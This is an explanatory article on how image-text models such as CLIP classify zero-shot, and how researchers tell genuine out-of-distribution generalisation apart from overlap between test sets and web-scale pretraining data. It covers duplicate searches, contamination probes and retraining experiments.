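# Zero-shot and out-of-distribution generalisation in image-text models: telling it apart from overlap with the training data

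## How image-text models classify without task-specific examples, and what their test sets measure

An image-text model is a neural network that learns from images paired with text, usually captioned pictures from the web. The best-known family began with CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021. A trained model can sort pictures into categories that a user types in, such as bird species or makes of car, without labelled examples of each one. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. On ImageNet, the standard test of recognising objects in photographs, CLIP classifies 76.2% of images correctly this way. That matches ResNet-50, an older network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs.

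A high zero-shot score is hard to interpret. CLIP was pretrained on 400 million image-caption pairs, a collection large enough that it may include some of the test images, very similar pictures, or thousands of captioned examples of the category being tested. A high score could therefore mean that the model can handle new material, or that the test contained little of it. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of how the model works and where its test sets came from.

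### Training on matched and mismatched pairs

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how CLIP's developers gathered the image-text pairs. They searched public web sources for text containing any of 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs per query, so that popular subjects would not dominate the data.

The model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a list of the same size. To produce an embedding, the model normalises each list, rescaling it as a vector to length 1 so that only its direction matters. It compares two embeddings by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. Because the embeddings have length 1, this sum is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are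 at right angles.

Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every caption, about a billion comparisons. For each image exactly one caption in the batch is the right one. The loss for image i, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss(i) = −log [ exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)/τ) ]

Here s(i,j) is the cosine similarity of image i and caption j, and τ is the temperature, a small number that the model learns during training. The loss is low when an image is much more similar to its own caption than to any of the other 32,767. The model also computes the loss from each caption to all the images, and trains on the average of the two. The method is called "contrastive" because it contrasts correct pairs with incorrect ones.

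Radford and colleagues first tried training a network to predict each caption word by word. A simpler version that predicted only which words occurred, regardless of order, learned to recognise ImageNet's classes three times faster, and switching to the contrastive objective improved efficiency by a further factor of four.

### From matching captions to naming classes

Zero-shot classification reuses the matching game, with class names standing in for captions:

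1. Put each class name into a template, the prompt, such as "a photo of a dog".
2. Run each prompt through the text encoder and normalise the output. The class embeddings then serve for every image in the test.
3. Run the image through the image encoder and normalise that too.
4. Take the cosine similarity of the image to each class, divide by the temperature, and convert the results into probabilities with the softmax function, p(k) = exp(s(k)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(j)/τ). The class with the highest probability is the answer.

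Suppose the image is a pencil sketch of a dog, the classes are dog, cat and chair, and the temperature is 0.01 (the lowest value CLIP's training allowed). The similarities below are invented.

| Prompt | Cosine similarity | Divided by 0.01 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a dog | 0.27 | 27 | 95.2% |
| a photo of a cat | 0.24 | 24 | 4.7% |
| a photo of a chair | 0.19 | 19 | 0.03% |

If the exponential for "dog" is scaled to 1, the one for "cat" is e⁻³, or about 0.050, and the one for "chair" is e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. The three add up to about 1.050, so the probability of "dog" is 1/1.050, or about 0.952. A gap of 0.03 in similarity therefore gives "dog" odds of about twenty to one over "cat". The word "photo" is wrong for a sketch, but it appears in all three prompts.

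These probabilities only compare the listed classes. Given a picture of a horse, the model would still divide 100% among dog, cat and chair. Adding "wolf" to the list may lower the probability for "dog", even though the model hasn't changed. Accuracy therefore depends on the list of classes as well as the model.

A model's zero-shot accuracy depends on the prompts used. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine, and the class name alone doesn't distinguish them. Using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the label alone raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging the text embeddings from 80 different prompts added another 3.5 points.

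### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

In the older usage, zero-shot learning means recognising categories that were absent from training. For example, a system that has seen horses but never zebras is told that a zebra looks like a striped horse, and then has to pick out the zebra. The experimenter deliberately keeps the test classes out of the training data, so they are known to be new to the system.

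Radford and colleagues say they use "zero-shot" in a broader sense, for generalisation to datasets the model hasn't trained on. CLIP gets no labelled training examples from the downstream task, the task on which someone tests or uses the pretrained model, but nobody excluded that task's classes from the pretraining data. The 500,000 queries used to collect that data included every entry in WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English from which ImageNet takes its class names. CLIP's developers had in effect searched the web for captions containing the names of ImageNet's classes.

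That's a sensible way to build a useful model, and the broader definition allows it. But someone now has to check whether the test classes are new, which the design of the experiment settled under the old definition. This means looking for contamination, the presence in the training data of material that a test was meant to hold back, whether single items or a whole category of image.

Test data can also influence a model without entering its training set, and searching the pretraining data won't reveal this influence. Radford and colleagues admit that they repeatedly checked accuracy on full validation sets, often with thousands of labelled examples, while developing CLIP, and they call this unrealistic for true zero-shot use. They also describe their main collection of 27 test datasets as "undeniably co-adapted with the development and capabilities of CLIP".

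### ImageNet and the test sets built from it

Much of the evidence about CLIP's generalisation comes from a few test sets that researchers built before CLIP to challenge models trained on ImageNet. ImageNet consists of web photographs in 1,000 classes. Each newer set keeps some or all of those classes and changes something else.

Of the ImageNet variants used as test sets, ImageNetV2 differs least from the original. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original collection process as closely as they could, using the same photo-sharing site, a similar range of upload dates and the same instructions for the people checking labels. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The ranking of the models hardly changed, which is evidence against the idea that years of tuning had fitted them to the old test images. Recht and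 colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images, and they recovered the original scores almost exactly by choosing only the easiest candidates. A later reanalysis attributed most of the drop to statistical bias in how they selected images, and estimated the remainder at 3.6 points.

ImageNet-Sketch tests ImageNet's classes with sketches instead of photographs. To build it, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name, limited the results to black and white, and removed bad ones by hand. When a class had fewer than 50 images, they made up the difference with flipped and rotated copies.

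ImageNet-R (R for renditions) is broader, with drawings, paintings, sculptures, toys, tattoos and other depictions of objects rather than photographs of them. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected the images mainly from Flickr. They found that a ResNet-50's error rate rose from 7.9% on ordinary photographs of the same classes to 63.9% on the renditions. They also added the line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so good results on the two sets aren't independent evidence.

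ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that ResNet-50 models misclassified. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues downloaded many images and removed every one that a pair of ResNet-50s could classify. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained after this filter, 1,452 remained after a second filter for variety, and 80 were in the final selection. The distribution shift is defined only by what confuses a ResNet-50, and people still classify about 90% of the images correctly.

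The last set, ObjectNet, consists of new photographs that crowd workers took with a phone app. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues randomised the background, the object's rotation and the camera angle so that models can't rely on objects appearing upright in their usual surroundings. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that the set has 50,000 images in 313 categories, and that 113 of those categories, with 18,574 images, are also in ImageNet. The abstract of *ObjectNet* reports that recognition systems did 40–45% worse on it than on other benchmarks.

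The accuracies in the table are for one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models, ViT-B/32, as listed by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*

| Test set | Images | ImageNet classes | What differs from ImageNet | CLIP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 50,000 | 1,000 | nothing | 63.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | fresh photographs, same recipe | 56.0% |
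| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | black-and-white sketches | 42.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | renditions of many kinds | 69.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | photographs that fooled a ResNet-50 | 31.4% |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 113 | background, rotation, viewpoint | 44.1% |

ImageNet-R has a fifth as many classes as ImageNet, and its makers avoided near-identical ones such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. CLIP's higher score on ImageNet-R in the last column therefore doesn't show that it classifies renditions more accurately than photographs. A fair comparison would use ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes.

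### Changed pictures and changed classes

All five sets change how the images look but keep the labels, which is called covariate shift. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines it for an image x and its label y. The distribution of images, P(x), differs between training and test, while the probability of a label given the image, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, a photograph and a drawing of a beagle are both labelled "beagle".

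Semantic shift changes which classes occur. In the formal definition, the training and test data share no classes. ImageNet-O, the companion to ImageNet-A, tests this kind of shift with 2,000 images that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes but that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of them. For instance, it includes images of *T. rex*, which is not an ImageNet class, although triceratops is. Since no available label is correct, the test measures whether a model's confidence drops.

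Earlier work on zero-shot learning was about semantic shift, while most claims about CLIP's robustness are about covariate shift. Both are called "out-of-distribution" (OOD), which means differing systematically from a training set, so the term is incomplete unless that training set is specified. For example, ImageNet-O's images come from a larger edition of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, and its creators warn that the test becomes trivial for any model trained on that edition.

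Semantic shift is especially hard to define for a model trained on the web, because there is no list of training classes to check a test class against. Lin and colleagues call category-based definitions ill-posed and unverifiable for such models. They propose counting an object as OOD if it is marginal to its scene or appears in an unusual form. They are right that no clean boundary exists. "Unverifiable" is fair for CLIP's pretraining data, which OpenAI has never released, but too strong for public collections, where anyone can search the captions for a class name.

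### Foreign to ImageNet, familiar to the web

Sketches are out of distribution for ImageNet because the people who labelled it had instructions to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." A crawl of captioned web images has no such rule. ImageNet-Sketch was collected from Google Images, which also draws on the web, so a crawl can include similar sketches.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues encountered this problem in 2020, some months before CLIP was released. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, with about ten times the labelled data, hardly improved performance on ImageNet-R. Pretraining on a billion Instagram images could help, but Instagram includes renditions, which ImageNet excludes, so they did not attribute the gain to pretraining itself.

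Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the difference for CLIP-style models using LAION-400M, a public crawl of about 400 million image-caption pairs. They found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near duplicates (copies with small changes such as a crop or a shift) in LAION-400M, while only 0.04% have them in ImageNet's training set. For ImageNet's ordinary validation photographs the pattern reverses, with 0.14% in LAION-400M and 2.67% in ImageNet's training set. Images in ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R also tend to have closer nearest matches in LAION-400M than in ImageNet's training set, whether or not those matches are duplicates. For ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, they saw no significant difference between the two training sets. Overlap is therefore most concerning for the tests of style, where CLIP's advantage over older models has attracted a lot of the attention.

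ObjectNet has some extra protection against overlap with training data. Its photographs were new when the dataset was released, and its licence forbids using them to tune any model. Anyone who posts one online must keep its one-pixel red border, which should make copies easier to recognise.

CLIP can also do poorly on easy test sets. Radford and colleagues report that it gets only 88% on MNIST, a decades-old set of handwritten digits, which is worse than logistic regression on the raw pixels, a very simple method. When they searched the pretraining data, they found almost nothing that resembled MNIST digits. They conclude that CLIP does little to fix the brittleness of deep learning and relies on the hope that, with enough varied data, everything will be in-distribution. This one failure doesn't prove that CLIP succeeds elsewhere because the test images resemble its training data, but it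 does show that the tests that count as OOD for CLIP differ from those for an ImageNet model.

### Effective robustness

The usual measure of robustness on these test sets predates CLIP and has the same problem. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) set out to separate robustness from accuracy. They imagine one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points between the two tests, compared with only 5 for the first.

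Their solution was to ask how a model does compared with what its standard accuracy would predict. They plotted standard against shifted accuracy for 78 ordinary ImageNet models, found that the points fell close to a line (after stretching the axes with a logit scale), and used the line as the baseline β. The effective robustness of a model f is then

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

with acc₁ the accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ the accuracy on the shifted one.

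For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line, new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2, which is close enough for illustration. The CLIP model in the table above scored 63.4% on ImageNet, so the line predicts 1.11 × 63.4 − 20.2, or about 50.2%, on ImageNetV2. The model scored 56.0%, so its effective robustness is about 5.8 points.

Before CLIP, positive values were rare and small. Among the more accurate models that Taori and colleagues tested on shifts of this kind, the main exceptions had trained on far more data than the rest, and they gained only 1 to 2 points. Some models with plenty of extra data gained nothing. CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on seven shifted sets. When Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to CLIP's embeddings using ImageNet's training images, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy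 on the shifted sets fell slightly.

These results are striking, but the baseline comes from models trained on ImageNet. A value of ρ well above zero on ImageNet-Sketch means that CLIP classifies sketches more accurately than ImageNet models that match it on photographs. It does not show whether CLIP generalised to an unfamiliar style or had seen many sketches in training, and later work traced its robustness mainly to its training data. Radford and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a zero-shot model can still exploit accidental patterns if its pretraining data and the test share them.

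### Five ways to overlap

An image can be "in the training data" in several senses, and the same image, such as a pencil sketch of a beagle from ImageNet-Sketch, can meet some of them but not others.

- The pretraining data may contain a copied item, the same drawing, perhaps cropped or resized.
- It may contain similar images, such as another artist's pencil sketch of a beagle in the same pose. No search for copies would report it, yet it might help the model nearly as much.
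- It may share the style. Thousands of pencil sketches of cats and chairs would teach a model how outlines stand for objects, even if none of them showed a dog. Sketches in this sense form a domain, a group of images with a common look or source.
- It may share the concept, the thing that the class name refers to. Photographs captioned "our beagle at the beach" teach the model what a beagle is without a single drawing. Neighbouring concepts muddy this, since a model that has seen many foxhounds is hardly a stranger to beagles, and judging how much they help requires some measure of semantic distance.
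- It may share the combination. Any sketch of a dog, however little it resembles the test image, puts the style and the concept together. If the pretraining data had sketches of other things and photographs of dogs but no sketches of dogs, a correct answer would be a case of compositional generalisation: handling a combination whose parts the model had seen only separately. Mayilvahanan and colleagues left open whether CLIP can do this.

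## Searching the pretraining data for copies of test items

Evaluators usually start by looking for copied test items because they are the easiest kind of overlap to look for. They can search the pretraining data for every test image if the data is public, but otherwise they have to infer copying from the model's answers. Both methods can flag items that weren't copied, and even a correct count of the copies doesn't show how much they helped the model.

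### The search, step by step

For public data, the usual procedure goes like this:

1. Run every test image and every training image through an image encoder to get their embeddings.
2. For each test image, find its nearest neighbour, the training image with the highest cosine similarity to it.
3. Set a threshold, and count a pair as a match if its similarity is higher.
4. Look at the matches. If many of them aren't copies, raise the threshold. If pairs just below it are copies, lower it.
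5. Divide the test into overlapping images (those with a match) and clean images (the rest), and compare the model's accuracy on all images, the overlapping ones and the clean ones.
6. Calculate a confidence interval for the accuracy on the overlapping images, since there are often few of them.

The results of the search depend heavily on the encoder used to compare images. Radford and colleagues first tried CLIP's own embeddings, which reflect what a picture shows more than whether it is the same picture. Photos of different soccer balls, or of different flowers of one species, had almost perfect similarity. Two copies of a picture of fur or stripes could have surprisingly low similarity if different software had resized them.

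They therefore trained a separate detector, a ResNet-50, on about 30 million of the pretraining images. The training used the same kind of contrastive loss as CLIP, but paired each image with an altered version of itself instead of a caption. The alterations included cropping, small rotations, compression and colour changes. By the end of training, the detector picked out the right match almost every time.

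Evaluators can now search for copies with a ready-made network such as SSCD (a self-supervised descriptor for image copy detection). *FineVision* (2025), which introduces a public training collection for models that answer questions about images, uses SSCD to compare the collection's images with 66 test sets. The flagged images remain in the released collection because high similarity doesn't prove contamination.

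### CLIP's overlap with 35 test sets

CLIP's developers measured the overlap between the training data and each test set, with a separate threshold for each set, rather than removing all copies of test images before training. Removal would have required a list of every test that anyone might later run, and any test missing from the list would have meant retraining the model or accepting an unknown benefit from overlap.

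A search of CLIP's pretraining data for test images from 35 datasets found no overlap for nine of them. These included MNIST, whose digits rarely appear online as ordinary pictures, and ObjectNet, whose photographs are newer than the pretraining data. No overlap was expected in such datasets, so this result suggests that the detector rarely raises false alarms. Across the 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2% and the average 3.2%.

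To estimate how much the copies had inflated each score, Radford and colleagues subtracted a large CLIP model's accuracy on the clean images from its accuracy on the whole test. The difference exceeded 0.1 percentage points for only seven datasets. The largest was 0.6 points, on the bird test Birdsnap, where 12.1% of the images overlapped with the pretraining data. Only two of the seven differences were statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when researchers run many statistical tests.

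The developers could not check how many copies the detector had missed among 400 million images, and nobody outside OpenAI can check either.

### What a 3% overlap can do to a score

The small effects are partly a matter of arithmetic. If a share p of the test images overlap, then

accuracy on all = p × (accuracy on overlapping) + (1 − p) × (accuracy on clean)

and subtracting the clean accuracy from both sides gives

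inflation = p × (accuracy on overlapping − accuracy on clean)

In a hypothetical test of 10,000 images, 300 have copies in the training data, and a model gets 70% of the other 9,700 right.

| Accuracy on the 300 overlapping images | Accuracy on the whole test | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70.0% | 0 points |
| 80% | 70.3% | 0.3 points |
| 100% | 70.9% | 0.9 points |

Even if the model had memorised every copy, its score would rise by less than a point. A large effect on the copied images can therefore change the total only slightly. On Birdsnap, 12.1% of the images overlapped and CLIP's score was inflated by 0.6 points, which implies that its accuracy was about 5 points higher on overlapping images than on clean ones.

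For 80% accuracy on the 300 overlapping images, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval (the range of true accuracies compatible with the count) is about 75% to 84%. This excludes the clean accuracy of 70%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. If the test had only 2,000 images, 60 of them overlapping, the interval would be about 68% to 89%, which includes 70%, so the same gap could easily be due to chance. Finding no significant difference on a small test set is therefore weak evidence that copies didn't help.

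None of this is reassuring when the overlap is large. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), which presents an image-text model for Vietnamese, searched the model's training data for images from KTVIC, a Vietnamese set of captioned images. Using SSCD with a similarity threshold of 0.8, it found near duplicates of 401 of KTVIC's 558 test images, or 71.9%. At that rate, a 10-point advantage on the overlapping images would inflate the overall score by 7.2 points. Removing these left only 157 test images, so the paper also reports results on what was left of KTVIC's training images. It found no near duplicates for another test set, Crossmodal-3600.

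### Why the clean images may be harder

Comparing accuracy on overlapping and clean images assumes that both sets would be equally difficult for a model that had seen neither. There's little reason to expect this, because the pictures that people copy around the web may well be clearer and more typical than the rest.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rises steadily with the similarity of the nearest training image. Accuracy was 35% for sketches with no similar image in the training data (a similarity of 0.38) and up to 69% for duplicated ones. Some of that rise may come from having trained on similar images. But a conventional drawing of a beagle is probably easier to recognise than an odd one and has more lookalikes online, so the correlation alone doesn't show how much of the rise comes from each.

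The bias can also go the other way. In Kinetics-700, a set of video frames, many of the matches that Radford and colleagues found were black frames from transitions between scenes. CLIP's accuracy was about 20 points lower on the overlapping images, but training on them is unlikely to have caused the drop. The images in CIFAR-100 are so small that the detector mistook different birds, or different planes, for copies of each other. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that such differences between the overlapping images and the rest could hide a real benefit from having copies in the training data.

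A second model whose training data had no copies can serve as a control. Suppose the first model classifies 80% of the overlapping images and 70% of the clean ones correctly, while the control gets 68% and 60%. The overlapping images were 8 points easier even for the control, so copying accounts for perhaps 2 points of the first model's 10-point gap. If 3% of the test images overlap, that adds about 0.06 points to its accuracy on the whole test. This estimate assumes that the same images are difficult for both models. Retraining the first model without the copies would be a more direct test, but would take far more compute.

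### Duplicate rates in LAION-400M and ImageNet

Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted near duplicates for the whole ImageNet family of tests, using CLIP embeddings and requiring a distance of less than 0.05.

| Test set | Near duplicates in LAION-400M | Near duplicates in ImageNet's training set |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 70 (0.14%) | 1,336 (2.67%) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,553 (3.1%) | 18 (0.04%) |
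| ImageNet-R | 297 (1.0%) | 104 (0.3%) |
| ImageNet-A | 5 (0.07%) | 10 (0.13%) |
| ImageNetV2 | 24 (0.24%) | 10 (0.10%) |
| ObjectNet | 0 | 0 |

Copying isn't peculiar to web data: models trained on ImageNet had similar help on their standard test.

A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M scores 49.4% on ImageNet-Sketch. If its accuracy on the duplicated sketches is 69%, then by the formula above the copies inflate its score by about 0.6 points. The copies would add at most 3.1 points, if the model got every duplicated sketch right and would have missed them all without the copies. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet scores 27.6%, nearly 22 points less than the CLIP model, so copies can explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage on sketches.

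The counts are rough, however. They rely on CLIP embeddings, which Radford and colleagues had rejected for this purpose, so some "duplicates" may be different drawings of the same thing, and some real copies may be missing. LAION-400M is also a list of links, and many had broken by the time of the search, leaving 377 million images. A model trained on an earlier download may have seen copies the search couldn't find.

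### Copied images and copied answers

A test item consists of an image and an answer, but an image search finds only copies of the image. A test photograph of a beagle may be in the pretraining data with the caption "our beagle", which includes the answer, or with a caption like "Sunday afternoon", which doesn't.

Country211 tests whether a model can recognise which country a photograph comes from. Both the test and part of CLIP's pretraining data came from YFCC100M, a large public collection of photographs, and 21.5% of the test images overlapped with the pretraining data. This was the highest rate among the tests Radford and colleagues checked, yet it inflated CLIP's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. They found that many of the duplicates' captions didn't mention the location, which may explain why the effect was so small.

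Training on a benchmark's images can raise a model's score even when the training data doesn't include the answers. *Never Seen Before* (2026) looks at composed image retrieval, in which a model gets a picture and a description of a change, and has to find the picture that matches both. CLIP did better on a benchmark after training on that benchmark's images, and larger CLIP models gained more. A search that looks only for copied answers would miss this benefit.

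The distinction between matching images and matching questions matters most for models that join an image encoder to a language model and write answers to questions. Their training sets often reuse the same photograph with many different questions. Removing every image that appears in a test would discard a lot of useful data, while removing every question that appears in a test would discard any chart paired with "What is the title of this chart?"

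In *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), Joshi, Yin and colleagues remove a training item only if its image and text both match the same test item.

| Image matches | Text matches | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | remove | the model could memorise the answer |
| yes | no | keep | a different question about the same image |
| no | yes | keep | a stock question about a different image |

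For images, they use the cosine similarity of embeddings from DINOv2, an image encoder that learned without captions, and a threshold of 0.95. For text, they join the question and answer and list every sequence of four consecutive words, or three if the text has fewer than ten words. The text score is

containment = (test item's sequences that also occur in the training item) / (all of the test item's sequences)

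and the threshold is 0.8. The score ignores any extra text in the training item, so it still finds a test question inside a long worked explanation.

For example, "what is the speed limit on this road? 35" has nine words and therefore seven three-word sequences. A training item that asks the same question about a different road, with the answer 25, shares six of them. Its containment is 6/7, or about 0.86, which is above the threshold. The text test alone would remove the item, but it stays because its image doesn't match.

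The procedure removed 0.19% of the training data after comparing it with 62 test sets. Most of the removed items matched tests that share a source of images with common training sets. For tests with no useful text, such as those in which a model must locate an object, Joshi and colleagues rely on the image alone and raise the threshold to at least 0.995. They note that they can't remove anything the language model memorised before it was joined to the image encoder.

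Their rule is sensible for finding leaked answers, but it allows the same image to appear in both the training and test data if the questions differ, and the retrieval result above suggests that this overlap might still help. Anyone claiming that a model was not trained on the test images needs the stricter image search.

### Testing a model whose training data is closed

Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can only test the model. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, do this by changing each test image so that a different answer becomes correct. Suppose a photograph shows a road sign with a speed limit of 35, and the possible answers are 25, 35 and 45. The method then works as follows:

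1. Pick one of the wrong answers at random, such as 45.
2. Give the language model GPT-4o the image, the question and the new answer, and have it write a detailed caption for a version of the image in which that answer is right.
3. Extract the outlines of the original image. Give them, along with the caption, to an image generator that keeps to the outlines, so that the new picture has the same layout but a different sign.
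4. Discard any new picture that doesn't clearly have one correct answer.
5. Compare the model's accuracy on the original questions and the altered ones. If accuracy falls, flag the model as contaminated.

A model that reads the sign should get both versions right, while one that has memorised "35" for this scene will get the altered version wrong.

To check the method, Park and colleagues contaminated two open models by training them on the test questions for up to three passes. The table shows accuracy on MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions that require looking at the image. The contaminated versions in the table had three passes of ordinary fine-tuning.

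| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, clean | 37.8% | 69.3% | +31.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, contaminated | 50.7% | 37.0% | −13.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, clean | 62.0% | 78.2% | +16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, contaminated | 99.0% | 56.0% | −43.0 |

All twelve contaminated versions tested on MMStar did worse on the altered questions. The method also detected contamination in models trained on paraphrased questions, which a search for matching text could easily miss. Another method makes the questions easier by replacing the wrong options with answers to unrelated questions, then checks whether the model improves. This second method missed all six contaminated versions of LLaVA.

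The clean models' gains show that the altered questions are much easier than the originals. This makes the test less likely to flag a clean model as contaminated, but a slightly contaminated model might also gain overall and be missed.

A more realistic experiment gave a weaker signal. The researchers mixed another test, RealWorldQA, into a training set of 665,000 examples and trained LLaVA on it for one pass. The clean model scored 4.3 points higher on the altered questions than on the originals, while the contaminated model scored 1.8 points lower. With 440 questions, a 1.8-point drop is a net loss of eight correct answers, which chance could easily produce. The leak hadn't inflated the result in this case, since the contaminated model scored 51.8% on the original questions and the clean model 52.1%.

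The method works only if the answer depends on the image and an image generator can make the required change. After filtering, 440 of RealWorldQA's 765 questions remained. In eight of these, the new picture looked so different from the original that even a contaminated model might answer correctly. The experiments cover only models that generate answers, not contrastive models like CLIP.

### False alarms in medical tests

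Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) showed in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* that contamination checks can easily mislead. They audited four open models on three public sets of questions about medical images, and also ran the checks on BLIP-2, a general model from 2023 with no documented training on medical questions. Any sign of contamination that is just as strong in BLIP-2 probably has another cause.

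The researchers first searched for copies of test images in PMC-OA-beta, a public collection of 1.85 million figures from medical papers. For the test set SLAKE-En, one encoder flagged 19 images, or 19.8%, and a stricter encoder flagged four. The researchers examined all 20 distinct images flagged by either encoder and found at most one true duplicate. The others were X-rays or CT scans of different patients from the same angle. Neither encoder had flagged any of 2,000 paintings or 2,000 ordinary photographs, so a check on unrelated images would not have revealed these false matches.

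The close matches didn't seem to help the models either. Xu and colleagues compared how much probability each model gave to the correct answers for flagged and unflagged images. Two models did slightly better on the flagged images and two did slightly worse.

Another check used Min-K%++, which measures how predictable the least expected parts of a text are to a model. Memorised text tends to score high. For each question, the researchers subtracted the other models' median score from each model's score, so a large difference would suggest memorisation by that model. CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision had extreme differences on about 24% of SLAKE-En's questions. Their 25 most suspicious questions were the same, and the researchers at first concluded that the two models had shared training data.

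Then they added BLIP-2. It had extreme differences on 19.8% of the questions, about the same as CheXagent (19.2%) and LLaVA-OneVision (19.6%) in the new comparison. Its 25 most suspicious questions were again the same ones.

The explanation is that models use different ranges of scores. Suppose a model's score on a question is g × e + b, where e is how easy the question is, and g and b are constants for that model. Compared with a median model whose constants are g′ and b′, the difference is

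(g − g′) × e + (b − b′)

If g is 3, g′ is 1 and the b terms are equal, the difference is 2 for a question with e = 1 and 120 for an easy question with e = 60. The researchers counted anything above 100 as extreme, so the easy question looks memorised even though neither model has seen it. On SLAKE-En, two of the original four models had low scores throughout, which lowered the median and made the others look suspicious on short answers such as "yes" and "no".

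BLIP-2 may not be completely free of contamination, since its developers also used web data. But Xu and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a simulation with no contamination, where a model had extreme differences on 30.7% of the questions.

The remaining check tests whether a model prefers the published order of the questions to random orders, as it might if it had trained on the published file. LLaVA-OneVision preferred the published order on the PathVQA test set (p = 0.002), but so did BLIP-2, probably because the file groups questions about the same slide. On SLAKE-En, Qwen2.5-VL preferred the published order (p = 0.0005) and BLIP-2 did not, so this result is the best candidate for real memorisation in the three main test sets.

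The clearest result came from a public copy of another set, OmniMedVQA. All four models and a fifth, the medical model MedGemma, preferred the published order, while BLIP-2 showed no preference. That copy is labelled as training data, so the developers may have been entitled to train on it, but it is a poor test of how those models handle unseen questions.

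## Removing the most similar training images and retraining

Copies of test images are too rare to explain CLIP's advantage on sketches, but web-scale training data also contains many pictures that merely resemble the test images. Researchers can measure how much these help by removing them, retraining the model from scratch and comparing its accuracy before and after. The experiment is expensive and makes sense only if CLIP's robustness comes from its training data rather than its training method, so researchers examined that question first.

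### Separating the data from the method

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considers five possible causes of its effective robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, learning from captions instead of class labels, using prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. Earlier experiments had ruled out the number of images. Training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy on both the standard and the shifted tests, but the model stays on the same line relating the two accuracies, so its effective robustness doesn't change.

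To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs, which already had class labels. They named the result ImageNet-Captions. They then trained a CLIP model on the captions and an ordinary classifier on the labels, with the same kind of image encoder. The classifier trained on all the images was much more accurate than CLIP, so the table compares CLIP with a classifier trained on only 30% of them, which reached a similar ImageNet accuracy.

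| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images, captions | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Classifier, 30% of images, labels | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |

The two models score similarly on every shifted test except ObjectNet, where the CLIP model is 3 points ahead. Both are much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder, which was trained on 400 million captions, raised ImageNet accuracy to as much as 38.3% but did not increase effective robustness.

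Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing most of the language from a dataset on which CLIP is robust. They started with an image encoder trained only on the images in YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images. Its training method, SimCLR, learns by matching altered versions of the same picture. They then fine-tuned the encoder as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

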